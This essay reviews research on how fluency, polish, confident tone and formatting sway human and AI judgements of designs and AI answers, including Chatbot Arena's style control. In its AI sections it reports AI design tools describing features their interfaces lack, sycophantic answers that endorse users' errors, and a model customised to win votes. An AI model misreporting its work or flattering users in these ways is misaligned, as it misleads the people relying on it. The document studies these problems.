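Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, describe how people can mistake it for a sign of truth. Familiar material is easier to process, so people treat ease as a sign that they have met a claim before. They infer that other people probably believe it too, and that it may well be true. But ease has many other sources. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*,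 list the contrast between text and background, the legibility of handwriting and fonts, the clarity of a recording, and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. A reviewer influenced in this way gives the claim less scrutiny because it feels right, not out of leniency or politeness.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested the idea by showing 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background, some in easily visible blue or red and others in less visible green, yellow or light blue. The students judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones significantly more often. The colour of a statement is no evidence of whether it is true, and it seems unlikely to signal a settled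 decision, so Reber and Schwarz isolated ease of reading better than most design experiments could. But the effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

Song and Schwarz tested whether people miss more errors when text is easier to read. They asked 32 students how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, after warning them that some questions might be ill-formed. Most people know that it was Noah, but they tend to answer "two" anyway. When the question was in clear black Arial, 88 per cent of the students gave the wrong answer, compared with 53 per cent when it was in a grey script font that was harder to read. In a second experiment, 60 students answered a question that confused Joshua with Jonah, and 47 per cent got it wrong in the easier font, compared with 23 per cent in the harder one.

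The difficult font also made students worse at answering a sound question. When students in the first experiment were asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives, 88 per cent answered correctly with the clear font and 53 per cent with the difficult one. The difficult font apparently made people doubt their first answer whether it was right or wrong, which isn't the same as improving their judgement. The groups in the Moses experiment were also small, with 17 and 15 students, and by an exact test a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

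Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, couldn't reproduce the Moses result. They put the question to 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston, and 69 per cent of those who read it in a normal font answered wrongly, compared with 66 per cent of those who read it in a difficult one. Their version had no warning about malformed questions, so a difficult font might still help people who are already looking for errors, as reviewers usually are.

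Meyer and colleagues mainly challenged a broader claim, that difficult fonts make people reason more carefully. The claim came from Alter and colleagues (2007), who gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Students solved an average of 2.45 puzzles in a difficult font and 1.90 in a normal one. When Meyer and colleagues combined this experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, 7,367 people in all, the averages were 1.42 and 1.43.

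They also traced the original result to a single puzzle, which 16 of 20 students solved in the difficult font and only 4 of 20 in the normal one. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students had solved it, so the group with the normal font had probably done unusually badly by chance. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a similar failure to replicate with logic problems. The original effect there was 0.64 standard deviations, but Many Labs 2, a large replication project, found −0.03.

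A few positive results remain. Díaz-Lago and Matute (2019), in *A hard to read font reduces the causality bias*, found that people reading a difficult font were less likely to see a causal link where there was none, and Meyer and colleagues think that difficult fonts may help memory. But the claim that easy reading makes statements seem truer has much stronger support than the claim that difficult reading makes people think harder, so making work ugly is not a promising way to get careful reviews. The Auckland result also doesn't look like a case of messy handwriting making people think harder, unless handwriting works very differently from a difficult font.

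Experiments with lecturers are closer to the case of a confident, well-written answer. *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2013 study by Carpenter and colleagues in which students watched a video of either a good speaker or a poor one. Those who saw the good speaker believed they had learned more, but they hadn't. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

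In three follow-up experiments by Wilford and colleagues, however, students generally felt more confident after the good speaker and also learned more. Good delivery raised confidence in all three studies, but the confidence was sometimes partly justified. A good speaker is easier to process than a poor one, but the audience may also think the good speaker is better prepared or more expert.

### One attractive feature raises other ratings

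The halo effect is the tendency for one attractive feature to raise people's judgements of unrelated ones. A reviewer who likes how a form looks may also rate it as easy to use or well thought out. Unlike the reviewer distracted by the colours, this one may have seen the payment card problem and still give the form a high score.

Kudrowitz, Te and Wallace (2012), in *The influence of sketch quality on perception of product-idea creativity*, studied whether better drawings make ideas seem more creative. A toaster idea shown in the best quality of sketch was 2.3 times more likely to be ranked the most creative in its set. This looks like a halo effect, since drawing skill doesn't affect how original a toaster is. Another possible explanation is that viewers may not appreciate a clever idea if they can't make out what the drawing shows. Kudrowitz and colleagues concluded that engineering and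 design students should learn to sketch, which is good advice under either explanation but doesn't help reviewers judge ideas.

Usability is easier to check than creativity because researchers can time people as they work. In *The influence of design aesthetics and user state in usability testing* (2011), 60 people carried out typical tasks on a mobile phone with either an attractive or an unattractive design. The attractive design was rated as more usable, but people took longer to complete the tasks with it, so the higher ratings didn't come from faster work. The longer times don't prove that it was harder to use, because people may have lingered out of enjoyment.

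Usability can also affect how beautiful a product seems. Hamborg, Hülsmann and Kaspar (2014) present evidence for this from a phone prototype in *The Interplay between Usability and Aesthetics*. According to *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, it is still unclear when looks affect perceived usability and when the reverse happens. A correlation between ratings of beauty and usability is therefore weak evidence that looks affected perceived usability. Establishing that requires an experiment that changes only the appearance.

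A beautiful design that is hard to read would distinguish the halo effect from processing fluency, because the halo effect should raise its ratings while the difficulty of reading it should lower them. The halo effect doesn't necessarily favour the most finished version, since Macomber and Yang's participants preferred clean hand sketches to computer renderings.

### Withheld criticism and missed faults need different remedies

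Researchers could measure missed faults and withheld criticism separately by planting errors in a design, having each reviewer privately list the problems they find, and then holding the usual meeting. Errors that reviewers list but never raise in the meeting are withheld criticism, and errors they neither list nor raise are missed faults. Few of the design experiments included such a check, so it is hard to tell which explanation accounts for their results.

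When reviewers are holding back criticism, a designer can make it easier to speak by announcing that nothing is decided yet, collecting comments anonymously, or asking somebody with no stake in the design to run the meeting. These steps don't help reviewers notice problems they have missed.

People who answer the Moses question seem to miss the wrong name, rather than notice it and politely answer the question they think was intended. Song and Schwarz cite earlier experiments in which people kept making the mistake even after researchers had warned them about distorted questions or asked them to find the distortions. Inviting reviewers to report errors may therefore not be enough. Higher stakes may not help much either. Speckmann (2022), in *Investigating Meaningful Consequences as an Attenuation Strategy for the Truth Effect*, refers to evidence that monetary incentives don't reduce people's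 tendency to believe repeated statements. Reviewers who miss faults need a different task, such as trying to sign up without a card or working out the price before they read the answer.

Experience might help if it teaches people that easy processing is a poor guide to truth. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) had people learn to associate easy processing with false statements. The usual link between ease and truth was easier to reverse when the ease came from colour contrast than from repetition. People who often see polished answers that are wrong may gradually learn the same lesson, but only if they find out which answers were wrong.

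The halo effect calls for another remedy, because a reviewer who sees a fault but discounts it doesn't need permission to speak or help finding faults. Deciding in advance how much each kind of fault should count would be more useful. When work looks settled, reviewers may keep quiet about faults, but they can also miss them because they assume others have already checked the form and don't look closely. Withheld criticism is probably the smaller problem for people who rate AI outputs. They usually work alone and judge something made by a stranger or a machine, so their criticism won't offend a colleague or waste a week of drawing.

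### From pictures to prose

Research on processing fluency applies most directly to prose, because many of the experiments used sentences. Fonts matter little in a chatbot, which displays right and wrong answers in the same clear type, but wording also affects how easy an answer is to read. Song and Schwarz cite a study by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) in which people were more likely to accept a saying as true if it rhymed, as with "woes unite foes" compared with the equivalent "woes unite enemies". Headings and numbered steps could similarly make the answer with the wrong price more believable, though they are not much like rhyme.

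Good writing plausibly has a halo effect too, since readers may take an elegant explanation as a sign that its author knows the subject. This effect is harder to isolate in writing than in drawings, because rewriting a vague sentence clearly often changes what it claims, while an experimenter can redraw a toaster without changing the idea.

A formatted report with firm conclusions looks finished, which suggests to readers that its decisions are settled. How strongly it suggests this should depend on what they know about how the text was made. Someone who has just watched an AI system write the report in ten seconds has little reason to think that changes would be difficult or unwelcome. A colleague who receives the same report by email, under a person's name, may well assume that they would be.

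The gap-filling explanation is more speculative for prose. The scrappy answer "+20 then -20, cancels, same price" leaves the reader to do the arithmetic, and a reader who does it will find the mistake. In the polished answer, the arithmetic appears to be done already. But a reader of the scrappy answer could just as easily fill the gap with a charitable assumption and move on, as a viewer might with the unlabelled box.

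Competition for attention may even work in reverse for text. A finished screen has more surface details to criticise than a pencil sketch, but a polished text has fewer than a rough draft, because the spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences are gone. Reviewers of a rough draft can spend all their time correcting grammar. If attention were all that mattered, polished prose should draw more structural comments than rough prose.

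## How people review polished designs and documents made by AI

An AI system can produce a finished-looking sign-up form before anyone has thought about who will use it, so the form's polish no longer shows how much thought or checking went into it. Researchers have only just begun to study whether reviewers have adjusted to this.

### Looks and function come apart

Asking an AI system for a better-looking program doesn't make the program work better. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compares 85 runs in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built an application. In 40 of the runs, the instructions included a prompt about visual design. Those applications got higher ratings for colour, typography, layout and professional feel, but they worked no better than the others. More reasoning effort made the applications more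 reliable but didn't change how they looked. In one run, the agent traced a broken drag feature and a blurred comment panel to a blur effect it had added for visual depth.

AI design tools also produce commentary in the language of professional design, which includes statements about features such as accessible contrast and tabs that work from the keyboard. These statements add to the polish, because a reviewer may take them as evidence that the work was done. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) compares such statements with the finished interfaces. The researchers gave 24 design tasks to five tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, which produced 120 interfaces. From each tool's commentary they extracted every statement specific enough to verify, such as one about adding a dark mode switch, and ignored vague ones about being user-friendly. Two evaluators then scored each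 statement 1 if the interface fully carried it out, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it didn't.

The average score was 0.75, which Imteyaz and colleagues summarise as roughly one rationale in four not fully appearing in the interface. The half marks mean that the share could be higher. If $f$ is the share of statements fully carried out and $p$ the share partly carried out, the score is

$$f + \tfrac{1}{2}p$$

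A score of 0.75 means that between a quarter and a half of the statements were not fully true of the interface, depending on how many of those the tools partly carried out rather than ignored. Claude scored highest, at 0.87, and Google's Firebase Studio scored lowest, at 0.53.

The tools did worst on tasks about function, or how an interface behaves, scoring 0.66 compared with 0.81 on tasks about styling. Each task also implied two unnamed design principles, such as preventing errors or letting people recover from them. Of the 16 principles in the functional tasks, ChatGPT followed six and none of the other four tools followed more than one. Imteyaz and colleagues required the tools to write plain web code without ready-made components, which may have lowered these figures.

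Imteyaz and colleagues point out that functional faults are also the hardest to see. A form that wipes every field after one mistyped date looks the same as a form that doesn't. But they studied interfaces, not reviewers, so they found many faults that people could miss but didn't measure how often people miss them.

### Screens that nobody could click

Romero, Wiese and colleagues (2026), in *Usable but Conventional*, showed 92 students ten interface prototypes for a system that plans activities for autistic pupils, without telling them where the prototypes came from. Five AI tools had each made one, and a researcher with design experience had made the other five. The students rated each prototype from −3 to +3 on eight pairs of opposites, such as confusing or clear.

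Neither the AI-made nor the human-made prototypes had a consistent advantage. An AI-made prototype had the highest overall average (0.72), followed by a human-made one (0.70), and another human-made one had the lowest (0.11). Averaging the published scores gives about 0.43 for the AI-made prototypes and 0.37 for the human-made ones. The study included only one human designer and one prototype from each tool, so it provides little evidence about AI and human designers in general. It does suggest that students form about as good an impression of a screen generated from a prompt as of one a designer spent time making.

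The prototypes were still images, so the students could not click on anything, but they gave all ten positive average ratings for being easy, efficient and clear. They were predicting from appearance how the prototypes would be to use, and Imteyaz and colleagues' audit gives reason to doubt such predictions for AI-made interfaces in particular.

The students rated both the AI-made and human-made prototypes as conventional, with averages of −0.40 and −0.52 on the scale from conventional to inventive. These figures don't show that AI-made prototypes are less original, although other researchers have cited the study as evidence that they are. Romero and colleagues didn't control how polished the prototypes were or collect comments, so they tested the effect of authorship, not polish.

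### What people type when Claude makes something

The largest study of how people respond to AI-made work is the AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026), published in February. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, that went beyond a single question and answer. They took place during one week in January 2026 (a footnote gives the year as 2025). An AI model recorded whether each conversation showed any of 11 habits, such as checking facts, that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use.

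In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a program, document or interactive tool. Users in these conversations gave more direction but questioned the result less.

| What the user did | Difference in conversations with artifacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Provided examples | +13.4 |
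| Refined the work over several turns | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, because with this many conversations even the smallest is at least twice its standard error. Lower engagement doesn't explain the drop in questioning either. People refined artifacts more often than other replies, and across the whole sample, users who refined the work over several turns were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't, and four times as likely to identify missing context. One would therefore expect people to question artifacts more.

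Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished. That would fit the idea that polish makes decisions seem settled, but the study didn't measure polish. It recorded whether a conversation produced an artifact, a category that includes crude ten-line scripts and may exclude chat replies with headings and confident conclusions. The data are also correlational, and even if making an artifact did cause people to ask fewer questions, something other than its appearance could be the reason.

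People may ask for artifacts when they have a different kind of task. As Anthropic notes, factual precision matters less in designing a screen than in a legal analysis, and somebody who wants a colourful quiz page has little reason to ask Claude to justify its reasoning. The extra direction users give could also explain the largest drop, which was in identifying missing context, because users who have explained their goal, specified a format and given examples may have left less context out. A fairer comparison would match conversations by task and by how much the user explained at the start.

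Users may also be checking the work in ways that don't appear in the chat, such as running a program or sending a document to a colleague. If a user comes back and reports that a button doesn't work, the classifier might well count the message as refinement, although it shows that the user tested the program. If this explanation is right, questioning should drop a lot for programs and less for documents, which can't be run. Anthropic's published comparison groups programs and documents together, so it can't be used to test this.

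Anthropic acknowledges all three explanations and still advises users to question polished outputs. The advice is sensible because AI-made interfaces often lack features they are described as having. But the index shows that people type fewer questions about artifacts, with differences of three to five conversations in a hundred. It doesn't show that they check artifacts less, or that polish is the reason.

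### Professionals prefer the polished generator

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the UI of GenUI*, come closer to testing the designers' rule because they compared a tool that generates polished mock-ups with one that generates rough ones. Twenty-four designers and product managers at a large software company each spent 20 minutes with Stitch, a Google product that turns a written request into finished-looking screens, and 20 minutes with MindSpan, a research prototype that produces plain wireframes. They used the tools to explore ideas for a new application that would help either office workers manage stress or parents plan weekends.

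The researchers expected rough output to keep people's attention on the main concept, but participants gave both tools a median of 5 on a seven-point scale for letting them focus on high-level concepts rather than fine details. Seventeen of the 24 agreed that the polished tool did this and 14 agreed that the rough one did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated the polished tool clearly higher for suiting their stage of the design process (a median of 5 against 3) and for producing mock-ups they could use to explain ideas to others (6 against 4).

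Screen recordings give a different impression from the ratings. With the polished tool, people made frequent small changes, for example to fonts and colours, and nobody started again with a new request for a different design. One designer said that getting a single finished design upfront had "framed my mindset into focusing on visual refinement". With the rough tool, people made fewer changes, and some reconsidered what the application should do.

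These results fit the rule, but polish may not explain them because the tools differed in many other ways. Stitch started with an open text box and went straight to one design. MindSpan made people fill in a form about the user and the goal, then choose among alternatives before seeing any screens. Stitch also had a panel for adjusting fonts and colours, which encouraged small edits, just as Visual Basic encouraged Plimmer and Apperley's students to line up boxes. Three people did ask Stitch for larger changes, such as a map view, but it ignored the requests or failed to carry them out. MindSpan's low ratings are just as hard to interpret. It was an unfinished research tool, and several participants were disappointed when the ideas they had developed in text turned into bare wireframes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the results to any one of these differences.

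The participants were also developing their own designs rather than reviewing someone else's, and nobody counted the faults they missed. A preference for polished work is weak evidence of how well people review it, since the Auckland students corrected the fewest errors on the version they liked best. These participants had volunteered through channels for people interested in testing new AI products, so they may have been unusually fond of polished AI output.

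People's reasons for their ratings are perhaps more informative than the ratings themselves. Chen and colleagues found that people tended to judge a mock-up by how close it was to the final product, so they took higher fidelity to mean more progress. That habit is misleading when AI generates the mock-up, because the first draft looks nearly finished even though there may be as much left to decide as before.

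### How cheap polish changes working practice

Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, interviewed 22 designers, engineers, managers and others who build software by describing what they want and having AI write the code. Several no longer began with carefully drawn mock-ups and went straight to a working version. One researcher said the priority at that stage was to see whether the flow made sense, not how it looked. For people who work this way, polish is a by-product they can ignore, and they may pay more attention to function than they did when they had to draw every screen.

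Others described stopping too early. One designer said that AI output can feel "good enough to move on", so people skip the harder exploration that might lead to a better idea. Those who did check carefully described it as a discipline. An engineer made sure to test whether a component behaved correctly, not only whether it looked right. A product manager was happy with an interface's appearance but wouldn't release it without security checks and code reviews. People may sound more careful in an interview than they are at work, but these remarks at least show that some professionals know a good-looking screen is little evidence that the product works.

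Prototypes that are easy to make can also reduce feedback regardless of how reviewers perceive them. The same product manager complained that with ordinary design software, designers and developers all leave notes and the comments pile up. AI tools let one person make and adjust a working prototype with much less of this back-and-forth. That saves time, but fewer people get a chance to question design choices, such as requiring a payment card at sign-up.

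A draft can now quickly become a product. *Lost in Code Generation* (2025) argues that AI coding removes the interval that used to separate a prototype from the real system, and that many of the people now making software can't tell which parts of it are fragile. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kobiella and others in which people expected to keep building on prototypes they would once have thrown away. This makes a missed fault more harmful. Chen, Knearem and Li (2025), in *The GenUI Study*, had 37 professionals use an interface generator for a week and summed up the results as a good first draft and a tough last mile. A finished look can hide the work that remains.

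Practitioners differ on whether to keep prototypes rough. *Rough, rapid, and right in the age of AI* (2026), an essay from the design firm IDEO, warns that beautiful AI images can make an idea seem "fully baked" and stop people from asking the most important questions. It recommends keeping early prototypes rough on purpose. Khan, Shokrizadeh and Cheng's *Beyond Automation* (2025), which draws on 19 interviews with designers, reports that the line between rough and polished prototypes had blurred. Some designers used AI to change a prototype's fidelity to suit the feedback they wanted.

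Adobe's *Unexpected lessons from an AI-assisted prototyping experiment* argues for realistic prototypes. A designer at the company used AI to build features inside a real app and found problems with timing, motion and unusual cases earlier than with static pictures. Mozilla's *Let your designs fail for the right reasons* (2026) similarly argues that simulations that only move from screen to screen limit what a team can learn about the whole experience. Both are accounts of experience rather than measurements, and Adobe sells design tools. But they agree with the older usability tests, in which a finished look did little harm as long as people used the product.

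IDEO worries mostly about renderings that people look at, while Adobe and Mozilla write about prototypes that people use, so both sides could be right. AI has made both easy to make, so a team that wants criticism of its AI-made form can send colleagues a link to a working version instead of screenshots.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied only the polish of an AI-made document, design or program and then categorized the comments people made about it, and a brief search found no study that did. Chen and colleagues call for studies that vary one feature at a time.

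The materials would be easy to make. Researchers could plant errors in one AI-made report or sign-up form, then have an AI system produce a plain version and a polished version. Some errors should be superficial, such as a misspelt label, and others structural, such as the payment card requirement or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the figures. The researchers would have to check both versions by hand, because a model may correct or add errors when it restyles a document. For a report, they could change only the layout at first, since rewriting the prose might change its claims.

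Each reviewer would see one version and list its problems in private, using the same kind of screen and the same commenting tool as the others. Raters who don't know which version each comment came from would then classify the comments as surface or structural and match them to the planted errors. The study would need far more participants than most of the older design experiments had. It would take about 120 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in restructuring suggestions in Wood and colleagues' chart study.

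Researchers could also tell half the reviewers that an AI system made the draft in ten seconds and the other half that a colleague spent a week on it. If polish works by making decisions look settled, it should matter less to reviewers who are told the draft took ten seconds. If it works by making faults harder to notice, both halves should miss about the same number. Detecting this difference would take roughly four times as many reviewers, which may be one reason nobody seems to have tried.

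## How writing style sways ratings of AI answers

Researchers have more evidence on how polish affects scores and votes for AI answers than on how it affects comments. A language model can answer the same question in several styles within seconds, and public websites collect votes on pairs of answers every day.

### What counts as polish in an answer

In text, polish includes a confident tone, length, headings and lists, technical vocabulary and smooth grammar. Length counts because a long answer looks thorough even if most of it is padding. A model can add any of these features without improving the content.

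The same features can also make an answer better. "Up 20 per cent to 120, then down 24 to 96" is longer than "96", but it lets a reader check the arithmetic. Headings help people find the part they need, and a technical term may be more precise than an everyday one. A confident tone is useful if a model's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 per cent of their length and asked five AI models to compare each with the original. The models picked the complete answer 88 to 100 per cent of the time, and this preference for length doesn't need correcting.

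Preferring a polished answer is an error only in some cases, such as when someone accepts a false statement because it sounds authoritative. To isolate that error, researchers have to ask people whether an answer is factually correct and then check the answer themselves.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early controlled study of this kind in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had five language models answer how-to questions, summarise news articles and write product descriptions from specifications. They set the style of each answer with an instruction that the raters never saw. One instruction told the model to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the topic well, and another told it to be cautious and uncertain. A third asked for short words, as if for a child, and a fourth asked for long words and technical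 terms, as if from an expert. Including an ordinary version for comparison, the study produced 1,500 answers.

Separate groups of crowdworkers judged the answers. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Another marked which error types from a list were present in each answer, and was told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. A third rated how assertive and complex the answers were, which confirmed that the style instructions had worked. Since the instructions could also change how many mistakes the models made, the three researchers carefully marked a subset of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

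| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers (% of answers) | Factual errors marked by the researchers (% of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 |

As the answers became more assertive, the crowdworkers marked fewer errors and the researchers marked more. The figures imply that the crowdworkers had a high false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept as correct. They missed about 43 per cent of the wrong answers in the cautious style, 79 per cent in the ordinary style and 91 per cent in the assertive style, or more if some of the answers they marked were correct. These estimates are rough because the crowdworkers checked all the answers and the researchers only some of them.

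Of the two aspects of style in the experiment, tone clearly misled people about facts, but technical vocabulary didn't. The crowdworkers marked factual errors about as often in complex answers as in simple ones, and the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. A firm statement may be easier to take in than a hedged one, which would make the effect of tone a case of processing fluency. Raters may also have assumed that a confident writer knows the subject.

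Hosking and colleagues also found a reverse halo effect. In an earlier part of the study, some raters saw an answer that a model had written for a different request. Raters marked more factual errors in these answers, even though the answers were no less true and raters had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters' overall scores depended most on whether the model had refused to answer, and much less on factual errors.

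Judging by the percentages, the researchers checked only 48 to 60 answers in each style. They found factual errors in 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Chance can't explain the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased.

The answers that raters compared differed in content as well as tone. Cautious models refused 24 per cent of requests, compared with 3.5 per cent for ordinary ones. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main results, but the remaining cautious answers still tended to be shorter and make fewer claims. Raters also worked quickly. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes reading two answers and checking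 both for seven types of error. Raters with more time might rely less on tone.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer endorsing a user's mistaken belief to one that corrected it. Such an answer also flatters the user, so this result isn't evidence about style alone. Hosking and colleagues cite another 2023 study, by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

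Good grammar can also outweigh accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

All these studies tested models that are several generations old. Newer models make fewer crude mistakes, and the remaining ones are probably harder to spot, so we can't assume the 91 per cent figure holds for current systems. Later researchers have mostly measured which answer people prefer rather than which errors they miss. Preferences tell us less about validity, but the samples are much larger and allow an estimate of how much style affects people's choices.

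### How leaderboards estimate the pull of style

On the Chatbot Arena website, visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The research group LMSYS set up the site, which later became a company called LMArena and now goes by Arena. It ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also the usual basis for reward models. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), its researchers asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. They suspected style, and added a term for it to the formula:

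$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta q + \gamma\,\Delta s)$$

Here $\Delta q$ is how much stronger model A is than model B, $\Delta s$ is how much more polished A's answer is, and $\gamma$ is the weight voters give to polish. The method is called style control.

Suppose the weight on polish is 0.5. If A's answer is one unit better than B's and equally polished, A wins with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 73 per cent. If A's answer is one unit better but three units less polished, the probability falls to $\sigma(1 - 1.5) = \sigma(-0.5)$, or 38 per cent, and a ranking that ignored style would put B half a unit ahead. The two effects cancel out when A's answer is two units less polished.

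The program estimates the weight $\gamma$ from the data. It can do this because the same two models answer many questions, and each sometimes writes the longer answer. If each model wins more often when its answer is longer, the program attributes those extra wins to length rather than to the model.

LMSYS measured length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and counted headings, lists and bold phrases. It divided each difference by the total for both answers, so that 20 extra tokens count for far more against a 20-token answer (20/60, or 0.33) than against a 500-token one (20/1,020, or 0.02). After rescaling the features to make them comparable, it got these weights:

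| Feature | All four features together | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Of the style features in the formula, length matters most by a wide margin. Lists seem important when the formula leaves out length, but they lose most of their weight once length is added, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

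These weights are smaller than the 0.5 in the example. With a weight of 0.249, an answer that is one unit better and three units shorter would still win 56 per cent of the time. If two answers are equally good, being one unit longer raises an answer's chance of winning from 50 to only 56 per cent.

But small effects can change a ranking a lot when models have close scores. On the usual Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, a weight of 0.249 equals about 43 points. In votes that Arena released in July 2025, only 63 points separated the first model from the tenth. A model whose answers were half a unit longer than its rivals' on average would gain about 22 points, enough to pass several of them.

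The rankings changed when LMSYS controlled for all four features. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Grok-2-mini, a small model from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first.

### Later estimates and current practice

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard built from ordinary chats, in which users occasionally compare two answers to their latest message. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20 per cent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. These raw figures also reflect which models write long answers. After controls for length, formatting and loading time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat took first. Controlling for length alone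 also moved Gemini to fourth, while controlling for formatting alone left it first.

People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may see a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from LMSYS's successor LMArena, added tone and the number of emojis to the formula. An AI model classified the tone of each answer from very negative to very positive. The weight for length hardly changed, at 0.238. Very positive answers had a slight advantage, with a weight of 0.029 compared with −0.026 for neutral ones, while emojis made almost no difference. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, but the small weights suggest that most of this lead came from other differences between the answers or the models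 that wrote them.

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell under the new controls. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Style control has since become a standard part of the leaderboard. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the ranking code that the company released in December 2025, including the extension of the formula that it uses for style-controlled leaderboards. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows the company applying the same approach to biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, it began counting votes from chats that it had converted into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the model on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a term for each bias. In June,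 it launched a separate ranking of AI agents based on votes and on users' behaviour, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again.

### What style control can get wrong

The main objection to style control is that it may discount useful qualities along with superficial ones. LMSYS itself raises this problem, using the example of an answer that explains its reasoning. The explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it better. If voters reward the better reasoning, the formula attributes their votes to length, and the model gets too little credit for explaining its reasoning well.

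In the earlier example, suppose that 0.3 of the 0.5 weight on polish reflects real usefulness, because clear layout helps people find and check things, and the other 0.2 is bias. Answer A's content is one unit better, but the answer is three units less polished, which makes it 0.9 units less useful. That leaves it 0.1 units better overall, so unbiased voters would choose it 52 per cent of the time. Its share of the actual votes is 38 per cent, which is too low, and its share after style control is 73 per cent, which is too high. The votes alone can't show how much of the weight is usefulness and how much is bias.

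Loading time creates a similar problem. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that spends extra time reasoning before it answers dropped from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning also makes answers better, part of that drop is a penalty for quality. Scale AI found that extended reasoning helped with harder questions but made little difference to easier ones.

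Style control can also remove too little of style's effect, because it adjusts only for the features it measures. The four features in the 2024 version don't include a confident tone, which misled the raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues. The 2025 version includes tone, but it measures how cheerful an answer is, not how certain it sounds. A calm, authoritative and wrong answer would count as neutral, and any votes it won by sounding sure would still raise the model's rating.

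Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use may care about readable answers and prefer the uncontrolled ranking. A researcher who wants to know whether one model's content is better should look at both rankings and be cautious if they disagree. To separate bias from usefulness, researchers need experiments that present the same content in different styles. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

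### Comparing people with AI judges

AI models that judge answers may react to style differently from people. Soumik tested this with 50 pairs of answers that had the same content, one with headings, bullet points and bold text and the other in plain prose. Five models judged each pair in both orders, so a preference for the first answer couldn't affect the result. For 30 of the pairs, two people also chose the answer they would rather read and use.

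| Judge | Chose formatted version (%) | Chose plain version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two people combined | 57 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83 | 17 |
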